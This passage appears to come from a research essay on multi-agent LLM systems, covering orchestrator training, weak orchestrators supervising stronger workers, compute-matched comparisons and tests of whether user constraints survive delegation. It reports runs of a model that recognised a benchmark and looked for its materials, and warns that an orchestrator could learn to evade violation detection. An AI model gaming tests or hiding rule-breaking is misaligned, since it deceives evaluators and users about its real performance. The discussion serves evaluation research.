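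A builder could penalize the orchestrator for each broken constraint, but would need a reliable way to detect violations. Without one, the orchestrator would learn to avoid detection as readily as to avoid violations, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

Training by imitation gives more detailed feedback. Ruan and colleagues trained their orchestrator on records of expert delegation, choosing the weights θ that maximize

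Σₜ log p_θ(a*ₜ | sₜ)

where a*ₜ is what the expert did in state sₜ, including the instruction, background material and tools it gave the subagent. This raised the share of questions answered correctly on GAIA, a test for general assistants, by 11.5 percentage points. If the experts always passed on the user's conditions, an orchestrator trained in this way should tend to do so too. But Ruan and colleagues measured success and cost, not whether conditions reached the subagents.

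### An orchestrator weaker than its workers

The Conductor's workers are far more capable than it is. One argument for the ordinary view therefore does not apply to it, namely that an orchestrator can understand what a subagent returns because it could usually have done the work itself. The Conductor is in the position of Demski and Garrabrant's initial agent, and its design has to work despite a large difference in relative scale.

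The basic Conductor writes its whole plan before any worker starts and never reads the workers' reports, so it can't judge them. It relies on what it learned in training about which model to trust with which kind of question. The training problems had known answers, and what it learned carried over to new benchmarks that also had definite answers. It may not carry over to research summaries or business plans, which can't be checked against a known answer.

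In an extended version, the Conductor can choose itself as a worker. It then reads the previous answer and either returns that answer or writes a new plan. It could catch an error this way, but a weak model may not recognize a strong model's mistake, just as the weaker models in Anthropic's scout test coped badly with a liar.

Samway and colleagues' results make the orchestrator's ability look more important. With the same Luna subagents, replacing a Luna orchestrator with Terra raised the score by 20.9%, and replacing Terra with Sol raised it by another 15.4%. A Terra orchestrator with Luna subagents still scored 10.3% below Sol working alone. The two studies are compatible because none of Samway and colleagues' orchestrators was weaker than its subagents. Their orchestrators also had to write or combine the code, whereas the Conductor only had to make a plan.

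### Comparisons at equal compute

As with Anthropic's 2025 research system, some of a team's advantage may come from extra computing. On ProgramBench, all-Sol teams cost three to seven times as much as one Sol agent. Samway and colleagues did not match the budgets. They measured efficiency as

η = (R_team − R_solo) / (C_team − C_solo)

where R is the score and C is the cost, and expressed it in points per extra $100. All-Sol teams gained 3.8 points per $100 when they used subagents only for planning, and 1.4 when they used them at every stage. With cheap Luna planners under a Sol orchestrator, the figure was 51. With Luna subagents writing the code, it was −12, because the team scored lower than Sol alone and still cost more. These figures help a builder choose between teams, but they don't show whether a single agent could have used the same money better.

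Gao and colleagues did not attempt an equal-token comparison either. They cite a 2026 paper by Tran and Kiela, which reports that single agents beat multi-agent systems on questions requiring several facts when both have the same thinking budget. But an orchestrated system can cost less than a single call to a different model. Qwen3.8 Flash Next with an orchestrator solved 93.0% of the programming problems for $5.76 per run, while a single call to Claude Fable 5 solved 90.4% for $61.11. Unlike the price difference, the accuracy difference could be due to chance.

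Anthropic's search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects comes closest to an equal comparison. It compared 45 agents that shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings with agents that each searched an assigned part of the code alone. With Mythos Preview, the cooperating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (about 10 per million), and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million (about 3 per million). Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. But about half of the cooperating agents' findings were outside the core code where the independent agents had to look, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable within that code. The cooperating agents apparently benefited mainly from being able to choose where to search.

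Splitting information among agents can also make a group choose worse than a single agent that has all of it. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as job candidates. The facts all four had favored the wrong option, and the facts that would have corrected this were spread among individual agents. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups of the other models in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. More compute would not necessarily have helped the groups, because their agents either did not mention the decisive facts or did not press them once the others agreed on an answer.

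### Measuring whether a constraint survives

A system can break a rule with almost no visible effect on its task score. According to pkm-wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, notes on an Anthropic post, some runs of Opus 4.6 worked out that they were taking a benchmark, identified it and looked for its materials. When Anthropic reran the suspect multi-agent problems with those materials blocked, the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

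A better test would measure success and compliance separately. The user would state a condition once, such as a ban on changing the billing code, and a competent agent could obey it without losing any points. Software would check the final files and the record of actions. The test would compare a single agent, an ordinary team and a team with the remedy, all with the same model and total budget. The model should stay the same because a newer one can narrow the gap without any remedy, as Opus 4.5 did in two settings.

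*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) describes a design that compares one agent given two requirements with separate agents given one each. The separate agents work in turn or at the same time, and in some versions they can see the history of each other's edits as well as the current files. A researcher could adapt this design by making one requirement a user's constraint, then measuring how often the constraint is lost when the task is split. The researcher could then add a ledger or a trained orchestrator and measure how much of the loss it prevents.

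Suppose an ordinary team finishes the task in 60 of 100 runs and obeys the condition in 57 of those. With a ledger, it finishes 80 but obeys the condition in only 56 of those. A normal benchmark would report a gain of 20 points, although the user would have one fewer acceptable result.

Such a test would not have to be very large. A researcher would need about 140 runs of each team to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that keeps a condition 95% of the time and one that keeps it 85% of the time. Samway and colleagues did 600 runs for each set of instructions they compared.
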